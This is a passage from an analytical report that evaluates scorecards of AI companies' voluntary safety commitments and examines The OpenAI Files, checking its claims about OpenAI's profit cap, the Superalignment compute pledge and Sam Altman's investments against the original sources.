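| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 100% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 75% |
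| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% |
| All questions | 30 | 53% | 67% |

The highest average was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but eight of the sixteen companies made no models that produce such content, and the researchers gave them all full marks. Each of the eight therefore received four points for a promise that did not apply to it, as many as Apple earned in total. Leaving those questions out for the eight companies would lower the overall average from 53% to 50%.

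The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but that added only about three percentage points to their scores. The members were the largest developers of general-purpose models, to which the pledges were best suited. For example, a company that mainly builds products on other companies' models has few model weights of its own to protect.

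### The weakest area, and an inconsistency

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, but the published paper is inconsistent about their scores. Its abstract puts the average at 17%, and its introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points. Its table of scores puts the average at 23% and gives Palantir full marks.

The conflicting scores for Palantir account for the whole difference, since the average is 22.9% if Palantir gets three points and 16.7% if it gets none. Palantir's overall score also differs between the text (37%) and the table (47%). The shortened version that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has the same conflict over weight security, and its overall average is 54% in the abstract but 53.3% in the results.

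None of this changes the ranking of the pledges, since the next lowest average is 34%. But it does affect Palantir, which either ties with four companies near the bottom or ranks ahead of those four. The researchers released their justification for every score, so a reader can look up the evidence they relied on and find such an error more easily than with most scorecards.

### What a missing point can show

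Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, yet seven of the eight pledges did not require companies to publish any. The researchers acknowledged this but thought it fair to score disclosure, because the companies had made their promises in public and had often spoken in favour of transparency. They also argued that their method treated companies equally, since each controlled what it published.

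This weakens the findings least on public reporting, because the companies promised to publish and reporting results privately would not fulfill that promise. The sixteen companies missed 40 of the 112 available points on this pledge, and only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations.

A company might still answer that the pledge did not cover its model. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model at the time. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. For a small company that signed in July, such as Inflection, the flagship may never have been powerful enough to count.

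Missing evidence is also informative for the pledge to reward outsiders who report flaws. A reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports, so a company with a working programme has every reason to advertise it. Eight companies scored zero on this pledge. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty programme, but the researchers withheld the point because the company did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. An outsider who found a flaw in Salesforce's AI would also have been unsure whether the programme covered it.

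We can learn very little from a company's silence about weight security. As with AI Lab Watch's security scores, a company may have good reason to keep its work private, and it may sometimes be unable to disclose information it shares with governments or competitors. The researchers replied that at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three security questions, so others could probably say more without harm. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it does not show that the silent companies had poor security. The study's most prominent negative finding is therefore among its weakest evidence of broken promises.

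Secrecy could explain a good part of the low scores, but probably not most of them. If all sixteen companies had fully kept their promises on weight security and information sharing but said too little about it, giving them full marks on both would raise the average from 53% to 67%. About a third of the points would still be missing, many of them for things that companies had promised to report or would normally publicise.

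Relying on what companies publish can also make them look better than they are. The researchers gave a company credit for a constructive step even when its other actions worked against that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nobody checked whether companies carried out the practices they described. A company's score may be too low if it keeps a good practice secret or too high if it announces one it does not follow, and there is no way to tell from the scores which error is more common.

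The results also went out of date quickly. Google scored 86% for public reporting, based on evidence available at the end of 2024. In April 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. The study was published that August, but its cut-off date meant the score stayed the same. Readers who took 86% as a description of Google's current conduct would have been misled.

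### Why Meta's results differ

Meta scored 20 out of 30 in the White House study, tying with Amazon for fifth place. The Midas Project listed Meta among the companies that had not delivered everything they promised at Seoul. These findings can both be right because they cover different sets of pledges.

The Midas Project counted a company as falling short if it missed any component of the pledge, while Wang and colleagues awarded a point for each part they could confirm. Under The Midas Project's rule, all sixteen companies in the White House study would have failed, including OpenAI. The Seoul tracker's finding that ten of sixteen companies fell short and the White House study's average score of 53% are therefore not comparable measures of how well companies keep promises.

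The subject matter also differed. Under the Seoul pledge, companies were to set thresholds beyond which they would not develop or release a model. None of the 30 White House questions covers such thresholds. Meta earned nine of its 20 points for marking AI-generated content, research on risks to society and work on society's greatest challenges. It may deserve all nine, but those points don't show when Meta would stop developing a dangerous model.

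Meta may have scored slightly lower in the study because of timing. It published its safety framework in the weeks before the Paris summit, after the researchers had stopped collecting evidence. The framework included limits on access to the most dangerous models, and a similar statement a few months earlier might have earned Meta a point for weight security, where it had none. The condition that so annoyed Johnston, that protections be "commercially practicable", might not have ruled out the point, because the researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction. A grader looking for loopholes could read the same paragraph and reach the opposite conclusion.

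Meta also disputed the standard, at least indirectly. In its own account of how it met the White House pledges, it claimed to have shared information about risks by releasing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that material as public reporting and required information sharing to go beyond what a company had already told the public. Their reading fits the pledge better, because companies had made a separate promise about public reports, which would otherwise be redundant. Meta still received three of the four points for information sharing on other grounds.

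### Replies, funding and readers

Neither project gave companies a formal chance to contest their results. Johnston invited feedback from anyone when he launched the tracker, and a forum user corrected two entries. Wang and colleagues don't mention letting companies see their scores and object before publication. They did read eight companies' published accounts of their own compliance, and explained where they disagreed with Meta and Salesforce. This gave those eight companies some protection against a one-sided reading, which companies without a published account lacked.

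The White House study's researchers could have asked the companies. They recount that the journalist Melissa Heikkilä contacted the seven original signatories for *MIT Technology Review* in 2024 and heard back from all but Inflection. Two of the researchers, Bommasani and Klyman, had worked on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has involved companies directly. For its December 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports on their own models and the index team prepared reports for six others, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Asking takes time, and companies may send claims that nobody can check, but a question to Palantir might have exposed the conflict over its score before two versions of the paper appeared.

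The study's only declared funding was a Stanford fellowship held by Bommasani. He was also involved in writing the European Union's code of practice for AI, which the paper describes as entirely unrelated, and Klyman finished his part before taking a government job. These disclosures are useful because the researchers recommended how governments should design future pledges. They wanted governments to word pledges precisely, tailor them to what each company does, and let the public check them, for example through a report from each company six months after signing. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, but noted that the page does not prove Anthropic met their standard.

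Journalists made the most visible use of The Midas Project's work when they reported xAI's missed deadline, which they could do without a grade. Nolan and Kahn similarly compared a single release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the promises Google had signed. Grades may be more useful to campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index of technology companies' respect for users' rights. The research drew on the index's internal documents and interviews with people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. It found that the index had helped social movements by giving them information that was easy to understand, newsworthy and adaptable to their own purposes.

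## The OpenAI Files: sources, presentation and reception

Johnston published *The OpenAI Files* (2025) on 18 June 2025, four months after launching the Seoul tracker. Unlike the tracker, the interactive website covers a single company and gives no grades. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, which released it, billed it as the most comprehensive collection so far of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, its culture and the integrity of its leaders.

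Field reports in *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*, an article for The Verge, that Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month working on the report. The report is more than 50 pages and 10,000 words long. It has over 200 sources, according to the Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

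### Four areas of concern

The two groups arranged their findings under four headings: restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. On restructuring, they argued that OpenAI planned to remove the profit cap and that investors had made their funding conditional on its removal. They also doubted OpenAI's announcement, six weeks earlier, that the nonprofit would keep control after all, because they thought the nonprofit's board might lose some of the authority it needed to hold the company to its mission.

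The most personal findings concern Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the journalist Dmitriy Filonov, whose summary of the main findings has the same name, *The OpenAI Files* says that colleagues tried to remove Altman at each of the three companies he had run. It also says that he denied knowing about exit agreements that threatened departing employees' shares, although he had signed documents that made the threat possible. And it accuses him of repeatedly lying to OpenAI's board, for example by claiming that the company's lawyers had approved an exception to a safety process.

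Under transparency and safety, The OpenAI Files returned to the exit agreements and added that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet release dates and discouraged employees from raising concerns. Under conflicts of interest, it questioned the independence of directors who had invested in companies that benefit from working with OpenAI, and noted that OpenAI had not announced that any director would step aside from the decision on restructuring.

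Only some of the material in The OpenAI Files concerns commitments. OpenAI set and published the profit cap, so a reader can compare that promise with the later plan. Altman's conduct at his first start-up may reflect on his character, but it broke no promise by OpenAI. The Files cover more than the trackers and scorecards do, and the number of findings is not a count of broken promises.

### What the sources can prove

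Field listed corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and media reports among the sources. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, also listed social media posts. The compilers mention employee statements. These kinds of sources differ a good deal in what they can establish.

OpenAI's own announcements are the best evidence of what it promised or planned, and when, but they are less useful for establishing its motives. The compilers wrote that OpenAI had "admitted" to making the changes to "appease investors". OpenAI had given investors' wishes as a reason, so the link is well founded, but the compilers chose the word "appease".

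A legal complaint contains one side's allegations, and quoting it proves only that someone made them. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued to stop the restructuring. Fortune's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk* (2025) reported that some of OpenAI's former staff tried to contribute to the case in April 2025. People who sign a court filing have more to lose from a false statement than an anonymous source does. Still, their filing is an argument by people who are not parties to the case, and nobody has cross-examined them on it.

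In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for better protection for people who raise concerns. The New York Times reported that OpenAI insiders were objecting to "what they say is a culture of recklessness and secrecy". The OpenAI Files reproduced that passage on its home page, but also used "A Culture of Recklessness and Secrecy" as a heading of its own. The heading omits "what they say is", so an accusation by some employees reads as an established fact.

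The strength of a press report depends on what the reporter saw. The OpenAI Files quotes a Vox article on exit agreements whose reporter wrote that she had seen the agreement itself. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, and those who refused to sign could lose shares that had already vested. OpenAI could easily have disproved a false description by publishing the text. It later responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, which concerns how it used the agreement and does not contradict the reporter's description of the terms.

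In 2023 OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a safety team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received that share, citing six unnamed people familiar with its work. Six sources are better than one, but readers cannot tell how many had seen the figures themselves. One of them also said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The article is good evidence that the team got much less than it expected, but whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the 20% was meant to be calculated.

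Statements by former staff need the same care. The home page presents quotations from three of OpenAI's former leaders in the same format, with a name, a job, a date and a link. Jan Leike, who had led work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), wrote on X in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", so there is no doubt about his wording. The quotations from Mira Murati, the former technology chief, and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder, are remarks about Altman that the journalist Karen Hao reported in The Atlantic. Murati made hers in 2023, well over a year before Hao published it, so readers have to trust Hao and her sources for what Murati said.

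Each of the three quotations shows that a senior person held a low opinion of the company or of Altman. These people were well placed to judge, but some had interests of their own. Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic, a competitor. The compilers said that no rival of OpenAI had funded or helped with their report, but this doesn't establish whether the people they quoted were impartial.

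Sutskever has since testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, quotes a report that Sutskever had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". This is better evidence of Sutskever's view than a remark relayed by a journalist. However, Mowshowitz also quotes a reader's summary of the testimony, according to which Sutskever had planned Altman's removal with Murati for over a year and got some of his information from her. If that is right, the two harshest quotations on the home page come from people who had been sharing information, so they support each other less than they appear to.

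The figure of 200 sources is a poor measure of how much independent evidence there is, because one former employee can speak to several reporters and each article then counts as a source. The compilers wrote on their site of "dozens of reports from former employees", while the Tech Oversight Project wrote in its press release of testimonies from "dozens of ex-employees". Readers would need names to know which is correct, and many of the people in the press reports are anonymous.

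### The confidential conversations

At the foot of the home page, the compilers describe the Files as a collection of "publicly documented" concerns. However, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, October 2025) reported that the source material included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and other people close to the company.

Both descriptions may be accurate. Johnston could have used private conversations to find public documents or check his understanding of them, then published only what public sources supported. Field did not report how he used the conversations.

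Readers can still check any quotation that has a link, and the conversations don't make OpenAI's 2019 announcement less reliable. But outsiders can't check how the conversations influenced the selection of material. A former employee with a grievance may have pointed Johnston to the most damaging material, or someone may have told him a fact that weakened one of the charges. When the compilers make a claim without a public source, readers can't know whether it is based on a private conversation, so it is safest to treat it as the compilers' own assertion.

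The compilers had good reason to protect these people, given the threats in the exit agreements. The danger became more concrete after publication, when OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston. He later said in an interview, reported by Frank Landymore of Futurism, that the company asked for every former employee the group had spoken to. But a short note on the site could have disclosed, without identifying the sources, that private conversations took place and whether any finding depended on them.

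### "Then" and "Now"

The home page's main feature is a pair of quotations from OpenAI, labelled "Then" and "Now". The "Then" quotation is its 2019 assurance about putting the mission first, and the "Now" quotation is its December 2024 plan for a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Files gives the date and title of each text so that anyone can find the originals.

Reading the full texts is worthwhile because both quotations contain an ellipsis. The words missing from the 2019 text include OpenAI's reservation about updating its implementation. They also include a sentence that would have helped the compilers, in which OpenAI wrote that the mission came first even with respect to the new arm's structure. The words missing from the 2024 text made OpenAI's mission the new corporation's stated public benefit. A reader who sees only the shortened version could think that OpenAI had dropped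 the mission from the plan.

Restoring the omitted words weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it, since the mission would still have been one interest among several. Quoting the full sentences would have taken little more space.

The "Now" label would also have been better as "December 2024", because the quotation was almost six months old when the Files appeared and OpenAI had revised the plan in May. The Files do discuss the revision elsewhere on the same page, and the quoted part, about balancing interests, still applied to the revised plan.

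Charts were another large part of the site. According to Field, they included the two groups' "best guess" at OpenAI's corporate structure, along with diagrams of the original capped-profit structure and the proposed replacement. The groups also made a best guess at Altman's investments, including Retro Biosciences, Helion Energy, Reddit, Stripe, Rewind AI and Rain AI. They believed these companies had some business with OpenAI, whether a partnership, a supplier relationship or only possible acquisition talks.

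When a company does not disclose its structure, it makes sense to publish a guess labeled as one, but relying on that guess for a firmer claim is a problem. According to Filonov, The OpenAI Files also said that much of Altman's fortune, which it put at $1.6 billion, consisted of investments in OpenAI's partners. If the compilers had to guess which companies he had invested in, they could hardly be sure what share of his wealth those companies made up. Anyone repeating the claim should mention this uncertainty.

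### The reforms

The OpenAI Files ends with a "Vision for Change" in three areas: responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. It calls on OpenAI to make decisions carefully and keep its commitments, to vet its leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest, and to honour binding promises to distribute the benefits of AI widely. Filonov also mentions nonprofit control, stronger oversight and a new investigation of Altman. He finds most of the proposals rather obvious and wonders who would make OpenAI adopt them.

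The OpenAI Files calls for a new investigation. OpenAI had already hired a law firm to review the events of November 2023, when the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had found his conduct did not require his removal. The compilers could reasonably argue that later reporting justified another investigation, but OpenAI could answer that it had already commissioned one.

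In the press release, the Tech Oversight Project reduced the reforms to three demands: keep the profit caps, put the mission first, and create robust oversight. The October 2025 restructuring gave the two groups part of what they wanted. It did not keep the caps, but the attorneys general required the mission to come first on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a critical requirement but regretted that it did not explicitly cover other decisions where commercial interests might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

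OpenAI revised its plan in May, a month before the Files came out, after talking to the attorneys general. Many other groups were pressing for the same thing, so the Files should not be credited with that result.

### An archive or a campaign?

When the Files appeared, Johnston told Field that "we're in an archival project here". He said they were showing what OpenAI had been like and what it was like now, and asking readers to draw their own conclusions.

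The OpenAI Files can reasonably be described as an archive. The material already existed, but much of it was scattered across court records, old blog posts and paywalled newspaper articles. The compilers brought it together, dated it and linked to it. They marked some uncertainty, as with the charts. Readers who dislike the compilers' opinions can ignore the commentary and use the Files to find the originals.

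Johnston said he was leaving readers to decide questions such as whether OpenAI has drifted from its mission, but the compilers drew many conclusions themselves. On the home page, they call the restructuring "the final unmasking of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth". They write that OpenAI's promises "repeatedly crumbled under the weight of market forces" and that Altman seems to embody the company's contradictions. The Midas Project describes the Files on its website as revealing "how the company has drifted from its original mission".

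The press release goes further still. Sacha Haworth, the Tech Oversight Project's executive director, says in it that the research shows Altman repeatedly lying to the board, engaging in "self-dealing" and refusing to spend money on product safety. The first accusation is also in the Files, but the other two are stronger than the findings that Filonov summarises. Self-dealing means using a position of trust for one's own gain, while the compilers' evidence concerned interests that might conflict. They also accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests and cutting the time and resources for them, which is serious but is not the same as refusing to spend money on safety.

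Johnston also used the release to campaign, telling readers that OpenAI had a legal obligation to each of them and that the restructuring might deprive them of "a slice of the future" to which they had been entitled. A charity does have a legal duty to pursue its purpose, but in the United States a state attorney general normally enforces that duty, and members of the public have no personal share to claim.

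The way the Files selected material is another reason to doubt the label. The compilers set out to collect concerns, so they had little reason to include commitments that OpenAI kept. Nobody could use the Files to estimate how often the company keeps its commitments. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, used a method that could produce favourable results, and they gave OpenAI the highest score of any company for its White House pledges.

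On balance, the Files are a work of advocacy that includes a useful archive. Johnston's description fits the quotations and links well enough, but not the headings, the commentary or the reforms. A reader who relied on it would expect a more balanced selection than the compilers offer. There is nothing improper about arguing a case from public documents, but the description would have been more accurate if it had said that the Files do this.

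### How the press used it

Journalists mostly treated the Files as a guide to things they already knew. Field pointed out that The Verge and other outlets had often covered the same material as separate stories, and that the Files gathered it in one place. She was most interested in how much OpenAI's executives and directors stood to gain from its success. Nolan, writing in Fortune two days later, also noted that the media had already reported much of the information. She focused on Altman and the former colleagues who had questioned his leadership.

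Rebecca Bellan of TechCrunch was more sympathetic. She called the Files an archival project, as Johnston had, but presented them as an effort to give the public a say over the people building AGI. NASCUS, an association of American state credit union regulators, reprinted her article as *The 'OpenAI Files' Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*.

Bellan seems to have misapplied one quotation. She wrote that senior employees had tried to oust Altman in 2023 over "deceptive and chaotic behavior", but the compilers had used that phrase for complaints at his first start-up, years earlier. The mistake is easy to make because the report collects accusations from three companies, but it presents an old complaint as a reason for the 2023 attempt to remove him.

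Other outlets made the Files sound more like a leak or an investigation than they were. The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* reported that the site "compiles internal documents", although most of its known sources were already public. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures* described a year-long investigation, whereas Field had reported a year of collecting public information. Republic World said in *OpenAI Files Reveal Power Struggles, Investor Pressure, and Broken Promises* (2025) that it had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to explain the site because the site was long.

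Some readers were more interested in the people who compiled the files than in OpenAI. Filonov began his summary by asking who they were. Within hours of the site appearing on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, an anonymous commenter asked who funded the two groups.

OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan. Its silence is not an admission, because the company was fighting Musk in court over the same restructuring and anything it said about the Files could have ended up in that case. But it also passed up a chance to point out errors, which left readers with no reply to weigh against the accusations. The compilers do not say on the home page whether they showed OpenAI their findings before publication. They should have asked for a response to such personal accusations and published whatever they received, even a refusal.

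### After publication

In August 2025, The Midas Project built on the Files by helping to organise an open letter that asked OpenAI to explain its restructuring. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, publicised the letter. When OpenAI's subpoenas became news that autumn, Field introduced The Midas Project to her readers as the group behind the Files. The subpoenas covered much of the material on which the Files were based.

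Officials' use of the Files is harder to trace. Haworth had urged lawmakers and regulators to treat OpenAI as warily as other large technology companies, and the attorneys general imposed conditions on the restructuring. But they were already examining it before the Files came out and could get documents from OpenAI directly, so a compilation of press reports would have been most useful to them as a list of questions to ask.

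The home page gives 18 June 2025 as both its publication date and its last update, and it has no list of corrections. It still describes removing the profit cap as a plan and OpenAI as having "a narrow window to reclaim its mission". Readers who arrive after October 2025 must learn elsewhere how the restructuring ended and that Sutskever has testified.

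## Three claims in The OpenAI Files, checked against the originals

Since *The OpenAI Files* was published, OpenAI has completed its restructuring, and the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 has made more financial documents public. We can now check the report's claims about the profit cap, the computing power OpenAI pledged to safety research, and Sam Altman's investments. OpenAI itself published the cap, but most of what we know about the computing power comes from unnamed employees, and the report's account of the investments is partly guesswork.

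### The profit cap

The OpenAI Files says on its home page that OpenAI "once capped investor profits at a maximum of 100x" so that the proceeds of AI able to automate all human labour would go to humanity. It adds that OpenAI had announced plans to remove the cap.

The original terms were more complicated. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it negotiated a cap on returns with each investor in advance. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. The company expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above an investor's cap belonged to the nonprofit.

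Later investors had different terms. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the initial round, so the published 100x limit did not cover its investment. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. Its writer had also misunderstood the cap, and preferred to describe OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate caps with its investors. "A maximum of 100x" is accurate as the highest limit OpenAI published, but *The OpenAI Files* also refers to "100x caps" on the same page, which a reader could easily take to mean a single limit for everyone.

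The same forum post cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not discussed or acknowledged this change when the post appeared, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for the original cap. The two articles may also share one source.

If the reports were right, the change mattered a great deal, because a limit of 100 that grows by 20% a year doubles in less than four years. After n increases, it reaches 100 × 1.2<sup>n</sup>. The last column of the table shows the less likely reading, in which the limit rises each year by 20% of the original 100.

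| Annual increases | Limit if the rise compounds | Most a $10 million investor could receive | Limit if it rises by 20 each year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 times | $1.0 billion | 100 times |
| 10 | 619 times | $6.2 billion | 300 times |
| 20 | 3,834 times | $38.3 billion | 500 times |

If the cap rises by a compounding 20% a year, a stake below it can reach it only by growing faster than that on average. Suppose a first-round stake had grown fiftyfold by the time the increases began and then grew by 30% a year. It would reach a fixed cap of 100 times the original investment in under three years, but would take almost nine to reach the rising cap. The nonprofit would receive nothing from that stake until then. So if the change was real, OpenAI had already agreed to weaken the cap well before it proposed to abolish it.

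OpenAI did publish its plan to abolish the profit cap. In a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI posted, Altman wrote that the "complex capped-profit structure" had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors. The letter promised "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Fortune (2025) reported that the change would remove the cap, and quoted Altman's more practical reasons: demand for AI tools was greater than expected, and better access to capital would make acquisitions easier. At the trial, he called a for-profit structure the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

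The argument about competitors is less convincing than the argument about capital. If many companies will share the profits from AGI, few investors in any one of them are likely to earn 100 times their money, so a cap at that level would rarely cost them anything. Yet *The OpenAI Files* reports that investors had made funding conditional on unlimited returns. Either those investors thought they might reach their caps, which for many were probably far below 100 times their investment, or they wanted ordinary shares, which are easier to value and sell.

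OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025. According to OpenAI, every shareholder in the new corporation now owns the same type of stock and shares proportionally in any increase in its value. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. Like the caps, the warrant would bring the nonprofit more if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, so it replaces part of what the nonprofit lost.

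If a first-round investor's $10 million stake grew to $3 billion, under the 2019 terms the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $3 billion, and the Foundation would gain only through its own holding. The Foundation may do better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, but it would do much worse if OpenAI came to earn a large part of the world's income, which is the case the cap was meant for.

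People who followed the restructuring disagreed about how much the nonprofit had given up. Mowshowitz gave his view in the title of *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, which also quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth only slightly less than all of Anthropic. McLaughlin's comparison shows that the stake is large, but not that it is a fair price for the right to everything above the caps.

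The claim is largely accurate. The OpenAI Files described the plan correctly six weeks after OpenAI announced it, and OpenAI went on to carry it out. The report should have mentioned that the 100x cap applied to the first round of investors. It is less certain that OpenAI broke a promise, because in 2019 it reserved the right to update how it implemented the mission, and the cap was part of that implementation.

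### The pledge of 20% of computing power

Another charge on the home page is that OpenAI was "deprioritizing safety practices as it races to commercialize new models". As part of its case, The OpenAI Files quotes Jan Leike's remark about "shiny products" and links to the post. In the same series of posts, Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", meaning computing power, which OpenAI had made a specific promise about.

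OpenAI made the promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI announced the team and dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, it said it would use this computing power over four years to solve superintelligence alignment, and that it expected many teams to contribute.

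Under either version, the amount was fixed in July 2023 and did not grow as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company's total computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the starting amount would be 1.25% of the total four years later. Even people close to the subject missed this. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet in which Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", leaving out the date. When AI Lab Watch launched the following spring, a commenter equated the pledge with about 20% of OpenAI's budget. Stein-Perlman replied that the minimum consistent with the wording was quite small.

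OpenAI also left the schedule open, and the four years do not end until July 2027.

Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the Fortune article reporting that the team never got its share, also describes how this happened. According to his six unnamed sources, OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter and gave the team of about 25 far less than it had promised. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including Mira Murati took part in the decisions.

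Most of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, but one disagreed and said it had existed from the beginning. This disagreement makes the article somewhat more credible, since people repeating an agreed story would probably have given the same dates. The sources said they feared losing their jobs or their shares if they gave their names. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

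In April 2026, a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a figure for the team's actual share of OpenAI's computing power. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it put the share at between 1% and 2%, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of it came from OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team's researchers believed the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because, she said, the commitment had never been realistic.

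Murati was the chief technology officer and had been involved in the refusals, so if the account of her reported answer is accurate, a senior executive knew that the team was not getting the promised amount. The figure of 1% to 2% is not directly comparable with the promise, because it is a share of the company's total computing power, while OpenAI had promised 20% of what it had secured by July 2023. If the total had doubled since then, the team had the equivalent of 2% to 4% of the original amount. That is far below 20%, but not so far below the 5% a year that an even schedule would have required.

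OpenAI answered publicly in the summer of 2024, after five senators asked in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office whether it would dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to research on AI safety and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He also maintained that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than belonging to one team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety measures.

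OpenAI was right that it had expected several teams to contribute. But the 2023 announcement was about aligning superintelligent AI, and it described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse and disinformation, as additional to the new team's work. If OpenAI now counts all of that towards the 20%, it has made the promise easier to keep. Altman's version also no longer limits the 20% to computing power secured by July 2023, which makes the promise much larger. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how much computing power it has used, for what, and out of what total.

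Another commenter on the launch of AI Lab Watch, anonymous and from outside the company, gave a contrary second-hand account. They had heard OpenAI employees complain that the Superalignment team had too much computing power, and had noticed team members describing it as a real strategic asset for when AI could automate safety research. This is compatible with much of what Kahn reported, because a small team can have more computing power than other teams and still get far less than a fifth of the total. If the team expected to receive most of its allocation later, the commenter may have been hearing about computing power that never arrived.

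So there is good evidence that the Superalignment team got much less than OpenAI's announcement had led it to expect. Leike has complained publicly under his own name, and several sources gave similar accounts to two publications, although some of them may be the same people. The stronger accusation, that OpenAI broke the written pledge, remains unproven, because OpenAI could in principle supply the rest before the four years end in July 2027. But after ten months OpenAI disbanded the team it had called its "chief basic research bet", and a promise that nobody can test for four years was of little use to the researchers who relied on it.

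### Altman's investments

The OpenAI Files includes a "best guess" at Altman's investments, from which Field named six examples. The guess combines three claims: that Altman owned part of a company, that the company dealt with OpenAI, and that the two together created a conflict of interest.

Some of the holdings were already on record. The Wall Street Journal's June 2024 investigation, *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich*, reported that Altman had invested $375 million in the fusion power company Helion, and that he and entities he controlled owned 7.6% of Reddit. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Reddit in May 2024, Reddit's shares rose 10% and his stake gained $69 million. OpenAI stated at the time that Altman had not led the talks. He had also recused himself from talks between OpenAI and Helion.

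Musk's lawyers produced a more authoritative list in court in May 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes the exhibit, which lists nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and the value of Altman's holdings at the end of 2025. His largest stakes were in Helion ($1.7 billion), Stripe ($633 million) and Retro ($258 million). He had sold his stake in Reddit by then. The other five companies were Cerebras, Humane, Lattice, Software Applications and Formation Bio.

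Four of Field's six examples (Helion, Stripe, Retro and Reddit) appear in the exhibit. The absence of Rewind AI and Rain AI does not prove The OpenAI Files wrong about Altman's holdings, because the exhibit covered only companies that had done business with OpenAI, while The OpenAI Files also counted possible acquisition talks.

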